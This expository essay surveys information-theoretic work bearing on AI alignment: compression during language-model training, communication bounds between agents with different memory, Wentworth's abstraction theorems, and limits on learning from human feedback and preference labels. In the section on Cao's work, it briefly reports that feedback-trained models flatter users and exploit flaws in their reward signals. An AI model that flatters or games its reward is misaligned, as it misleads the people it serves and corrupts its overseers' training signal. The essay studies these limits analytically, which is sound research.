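In a language model, the natural choices are the text so far for X, the text that follows for Y, and the model's internal vectors for Z. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) used this set-up to test Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky's 2015 prediction that neural networks train in two phases, first gaining information about their target and then shedding information about their input that does not help to predict the target.

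Conklin and colleagues examined checkpoints of OLMo2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 10,000 samples of web text. To estimate the entropy of the internal vectors, they compared each vector's direction with a set of random directions and calculated how evenly the vectors were spread among them. They scored how close a model is to optimal compression using the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which is at most 1 because, by the data-processing inequality, Z cannot contain more information about Y than about X.

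The 7-billion-parameter model followed the prediction. Information about the following text rose first. Around when the model's prediction error levelled off, information about the preceding text began a long decline and the ratio moved towards 1. The largest model behaved similarly. The smallest completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the limit. Across 47 open-weight models, the correlation with average performance on six benchmarks was 0.52 for the ratio and 0.76 for information about which of two answers human raters had preferred.

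These results are good evidence that training discards information in a regular way, but they give weaker support for calling the result "optimal". Most contexts occur only once, so the study replaced the full text on either side with one to four tokens (words or pieces of words), and most of its results use just one. Conklin and colleagues say their figures are useful for comparing models on the same data but may not match the true entropies. They also cite earlier work on small networks in which the second phase depended on technical details of the network, or in which networks generalised without it. A correlation across 47 models does not show that compression causes good performance. The preference figure measures whether a model's internal vectors differ between preferred and rejected answers, and a model could represent that difference without acting on it.

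If the account is right, pre-training keeps whatever helps to predict text. The developers chose text prediction as the relevant variable, and it overlaps only partly with what they want from the finished model. The benchmark results fit this. The compression ratio predicted scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but it did not predict scores in following instructions, while the preference information did.

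### Two agents with different memories

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, applies the theory to a pair of agents, such as a human and an AI system, that differ in how finely they can distinguish situations. The model treats each agent as a controller with a fixed number of memory states. Two histories of observations belong to the same class for an agent if no controller of its size can tell them apart by what happens afterwards. Agent A has more memory and sends messages to agent B. The distortion measures how far B's beliefs, actions and expected rewards differ from A's. If Q_A and Q_B are the two sets of classes, the *critical rate* is

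log₂|Q_A| − log₂|Q_B| bits per step.

Suppose A distinguishes five classes and B only two. The critical rate is log₂ 5 − log₂ 2, or about 1.32 bits. B already knows which of its two classes it is in, so A only has to say which finer class applies. But one of B's classes must contain at least three of A's, and a one-bit message cannot distinguish three cases. With one bit per step, B will sometimes confuse situations in which A would act differently, whatever code they use. If A can only send whole bits, it needs two per step.

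Nixon's main experiment uses a small artificial environment with five possible observations. A distinguishes 781 classes of history with 16 memory states, and B distinguishes 289 with one. The critical rate is log₂(781/289), or 1.43 bits per step, and the measured distortion fell sharply near that rate.

The counting argument shows that B must sometimes be confused, but not how often. It counts a rare class the same as a common one, so the critical rate is the right long-run figure only if all classes are equally frequent. A sharper benchmark is the conditional entropy H(Q_A|Q_B), the average uncertainty about A's class that remains when B's is known. In the same environment, this was 0.29 bit per step when the agents acted at random and 0.08 when they acted nearly optimally, about a nineteenth of the critical rate.

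A and B need a coding theorem to reach that benchmark. Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv had worked out the rate-distortion function for a receiver who already has some related information. Nixon proves only for pairs of classes drawn independently at each step that agents can match the Wyner-Ziv rate exactly and that distortion falls exponentially above the benchmark. The simple formula for the average case needs a similar assumption. For sources with memory, Nixon gives an argument rather than a full proof that agents can match the rate on average over a long run. Independence is a demanding assumption for histories, since each history contains the one before it. The counting bound does not need independence, but it assumes that both agents observe the same history, which is often untrue of a person and an AI system.

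Another experiment suggests how loose the bound can be. Nixon allowed less distortion as the histories grew from two observations to five, and found that A needed 5, 8, 10 and 12 bits per step, while the critical rates were 0.43, 0.79, 1.43 and 2.29. With five possible observations, there are 31, 156, 781 and 3,906 histories of up to those lengths. The bits that A needed are exactly enough to give every history its own number, so the codes in this test gained nothing from what B already knew.

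Nixon calls the applications to alignment qualitative unless they follow directly from a theorem. Nobody can yet estimate the number of classes for a real person or a real language model, so the formula gives no figure for either. The bound limits what an AI system with finer distinctions can convey to a human with coarser ones. Nixon also applies it to training on human preferences, but there the human is the sender, and the counting argument gives no positive minimum when the receiver makes the finer distinctions.

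The critical rate also counts every distinction that A can make, including those that would not change the best action. Nixon lists this as an open problem and expects leaving out irrelevant distinctions could lower the required rate substantially. The suggested method merges classes whose expected rewards are nearly equal, so it needs a reward function, which someone must also supply.

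## Which of these assumptions do alignment arguments about abstraction and human feedback rely on?

When someone asks an AI system to protect a forest, they are talking about trees rather than the positions of atoms, so the system's model needs something that corresponds to a tree. Some alignment researchers expect capable learners to summarise the world in much the same way, and John Wentworth has tried to explain why with information theory. Other researchers use the same mathematics to ask how much people can tell a system about their wishes by giving it feedback. Both groups rely mainly on Shannon's quantities and single-message inequalities, and rarely on his coding theorems. Their arguments also need other assumptions, such as that two agents make the same predictions, or that each piece of feedback concerns a new target.

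### What survives a long chain

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) compares the transmission of information over physical distance to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and it usually arrives garbled. For example, heat from a toaster reaches a thermometer across the room through successive layers of air, and each layer depends on the toaster only through the layer before it. If M₀ is the toaster's state and M₁, M₂ and so on are the states of the layers, then by the data-processing inequality the mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) never increases as n grows. It can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and far enough along the chain each step loses almost no information.

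Wentworth proves that if the step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ loses none of the information Mₙ carries about M₀, then some functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ satisfy fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and this shared value contains all the information either layer carries about M₀. In a sealed box of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble the details of individual molecules, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same. Physicists describe a gas with just these variables. Wentworth believes that most human abstractions are likewise summaries of the information that remains relevant at a distance.

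A chain that conserves nothing loses information quickly. Suppose a fair bit passes through 100 binary symmetric channels, each of which flips it 1% of the time. The first channel passes on 0.92 bit of information. After 100 channels, the output differs from the original with probability (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, or about 43%, and about 0.013 bit remains. Each further channel removes about 4% of what is left, so the information approaches zero as the chain grows.

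In Shannon's theory, relays may decode and re-encode, which lets the same channels deliver much more information. If 1,000 independent fair bits pass down the chain one by one, about 13 bits of information arrive. If each relay instead collects a block of 1,000 digits, decodes it and sends on a clean codeword, then by the random-coding argument the chain can deliver 800 bits with less than a 0.1% chance of error. This is consistent with Wentworth's theorem, because the relays have created a nearly conserved quantity, the decoded message. With a fixed block length, even that would disappear over enough links.

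Air does not decode signals or correct errors in them, so the toaster example fits the chain without relays. But some systems do correct errors, as when cells proofread their DNA or librarians replace damaged books. In such systems, arbitrary details can last a very long time, and the information that survives at a distance need not be a short summary.

Copying can also preserve information when no step conserves anything exactly. Wentworth calls this a loophole. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of an original, throws the original away, then cuts two new strings to match each of those, and so on. Every cut has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The average length drifts less at each step because more errors cancel out. The variance of the drift is σ²/2 at the first step, σ²/4 at the second, and σ² in total over all steps. If the original length came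 from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10σ, about 3.3 bits of information about it survive indefinitely. With only one copy per step, half a bit would remain after 100 steps and eventually nothing. Preserving the information this way requires doubling the number of strings at every step.

Leon Lang, commenting on *The Telephone Theorem*, called the mathematics "pretty tautological", though not trivial to prove. In Wentworth's proof, fₙ(Mₙ) is the probability distribution of M₀ given Mₙ. Lang therefore reads the theorem to mean that it is enough to know what Mₙ implies about M₀ to predict M₀ from Mₙ, and that those implications stop changing far along the chain. Lang suspected that Wentworth wanted the stronger result that quantities like temperature can replace the full distribution, but saw no general way to find such quantities. Lang also pointed out that the theorem fixes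 the thing to be predicted and varies only where the evidence comes from. It does not show that someone can discard details of a nearby object and still predict many different distant things.

A full proof followed in 2023 and covered the case where the information keeps shrinking towards its limit without reaching it. It also showed that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary, since it applies equally to a chain that preserves every detail. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect small summaries and later agreed that this was too strong. Critics also objected to the infinite limit, because a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away even though noise will erase that information long before it reaches another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this too, and later results deal with finite systems and approximation errors.

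### When can two agents translate each other's concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, do without the chain. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the predictions with latent variables, unobserved quantities that a model posits to account for what is observed. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses. The answer involves two conditions on Λ:

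- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they share.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂. In the approximate version, H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both small.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it and distant chunks share almost no other information.

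If Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation, it is guaranteed to determine Alice's variable Λ exactly when Λ is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's value is fixed, yet each determines Λ. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Bob's value determines Λ. Naturalness is also necessary because Bob may use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Λ must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

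Suppose, for example, that Alice posits a hidden fair bit, which two sensors each report wrongly 11% of the time. This hidden bit satisfies mediation. If Bob instead uses the first sensor's report as his latent variable, he predicts both sensors exactly as well as Alice does. But nobody can recover Alice's bit from Bob's with certainty, because one sensor's report leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the hidden bit.

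The theorem does not require long blocks, and its approximation errors are in bits. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bit of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves an average of at most about 0.12 bit of uncertainty about that majority.

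The most demanding premise is that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables. An AI system that predicts the world better than people do will violate it, probably most often in the situations where people need its help. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about some pair of observables. A rule in their appendix also implies that a small disagreement adds at most its KL divergence, in bits, to the error. But KL divergence accumulates, so two agents who differ by 0.01 bit per pixel differ by 10,000 bits over a million-pixel image, which makes the guarantee useless.

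Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observables. Suppose the positions of two particles are jointly normal with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. The two positions share 1.2 bits of information. Their sum and difference are independent, so someone who describes the particles by those quantities has no shared information for a latent variable to explain. Wentworth replies that physical interactions are local, which gives agents a strong reason to divide the world into local patches. Critics answer that physicists routinely use descriptions such as the centre of mass.

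Even when the guarantee applies, the translation may be hard to compute, and Alice and Bob still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables. The theorem also does not show that agents will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to do so, because every other variable that satisfies mediation contains at least as much information. Like the fungibility argument about channel capacity, this step requires evolution or training to find efficient representations.

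A related theory by Sam Eisenstat scores a code by how much of the stored information someone must retrieve to answer a given set of questions, whereas Shannon scores it by its total length (Demski, 2025, *Condensation*). Eisenstat proves that two nearly optimal ways of organising the same information have approximately matching latent variables, but some data can't be organised nearly optimally in this sense. In *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), he still asks for less artificial examples to which such results apply.

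### Can more labels get past the human bottleneck?

Models trained on human feedback still flatter their users and exploit flaws in their reward signals. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, suggests that one reason is the limited capacity of the people who give the feedback. Cao treats each person as a two-stage channel. What the person truly wants, U, shapes an internal judgement, H, which the person expresses as a visible signal, Y, such as a label. Each stage has a capacity, and by the data-processing inequality Y can carry no more information about U than the smaller of the two capacities. C denotes that smaller capacity, averaged over contexts.

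Cao then supposes that U is one of M equally likely targets, each with its own correct action. If a wrong action costs 1 and a correct one costs 0, Fano's inequality gives

average loss ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

This loss is a distortion measure, so someone still has to supply it. With 1,024 possible targets and a capacity of 1 bit per answer, the floor is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The formula does not include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot bring the loss below the floor.

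But Cao's model draws a fresh target for every label, so the system has only one signal about each target. The same inequality applies when a person gives several answers about the same target, though Cao does not work out that case. If each answer carries at most 1 bit and the errors are independent, m answers carry at most m bits, and the floor becomes 1 − (m + 1)/10, which reaches zero at nine answers.

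| Yes-or-no answers about one target | Floor from Fano's inequality | Lowest possible error, with perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A floor of zero does not guarantee success. Nine perfect answers narrow 1,024 targets to two, and the tenth picks out the right one.

Cao's claim holds if every user wants something new and gives only one signal about it. It would also hold if a person formed one mistaken judgement H and expressed it in every label, because even a million such labels would carry no more information about U than H does. Cao's model excludes this second case by assuming that both stages are independent from one sample to the next, though real people often repeat their mistakes. When developers want a model to learn a standard that many labels share, such as what counts as an honest answer, more labels can lower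 the floor as long as the errors are not all the same.

C also differs from Shannon's capacity, which depends only on the channel. Cao keeps the distribution of targets fixed and takes the maximum over the ways a person could judge and express them, so a value of C measured on one set of requests may be wrong for another. Cao lists measuring capacity as future work, so the formula doesn't yet give a figure for real annotators.

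Cao pairs the floor with an upper bound on the loss, taken from statistical learning theory, that involves the same C. The capacity term in the upper bound grows in proportion to the number of labels, which cancels the usual benefit of more data. At 1 bit per label, the upper bound is always at least 0.59 above the training loss, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible loss. The two bounds therefore leave a wide range of possible losses.

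### How much does a preference label tell?

Developers often collect feedback by showing a person two responses and asking which is better. They then typically fit a *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives every response a score and treats the log-odds of preferring one response to another as the difference between their scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, assumes instead that

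log-odds = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would find between the two responses after considering everything relevant, β is how much attention the person gives to that difference, and η is a default leaning, for instance towards the response shown first. Under this model, an even split can mean that the two responses are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that few people notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error.

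Suppose the two responses are equally likely to be the better one, and the log-odds that a person picks the first are +0.2 when the first is better and −0.2 when the second is better. The person's label then has 1 bit of entropy, but it carries only about 0.007 bit about which response is better, because the person picks the better one only 55% of the time.

Xing proves that the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows at least as fast as 1/(βΔ)². With log-odds of 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, the bound is 82 independent labels, and a simple majority vote needs about 270. Halving the attention roughly quadruples both numbers. Asking the same question repeatedly is a repetition code, and annotators can't use a better code because they only answer the question they are given. Xing also uses Fano's inequality to bound the error in learning a whole reward function. Unlike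 Cao's floor, this bound adds up the information from all labels about the same target, so it falls as informative labels accumulate.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people judge every pair correctly. In Xing's example, the true values of responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to each of the others 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are easy to see next to B. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A, because B beats C more often than A does. More labels of the same kind only reduce the statistical uncertainty around the wrong ranking. A better statistical method can't recover the true values from the labels alone either, because adjusting η and β can make any set of values fit the labels.

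No set of scores can reproduce those three percentages, because scores would make the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log-odds of A over C. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. Without ties and rarely compared pairs, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the total, measured by weighted squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and 4.2% or more in fewer than 1% of cases.

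This is good evidence that a single score per model can't fully explain the votes, but the misfit is small, about 0.001 bit per comparison after a rough correction for noise. It is indistinguishable from noise under some ways of counting ties. Xing also notes that the misfit could come from pooling different people and prompts, so it does not show that inattention is the cause.

In a second dataset, from an earlier experiment by other researchers, the differences were measured directly. In that experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. A choice carried 0.33 bit about which bar was closer but almost nothing about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bit about the size, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the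 bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing therefore suggests recording how long annotators take, which might help distinguish a close call from a large difference that they missed. Nobody has shown that this works for judgements about AI responses, where a person who overlooks an error may answer quickly.
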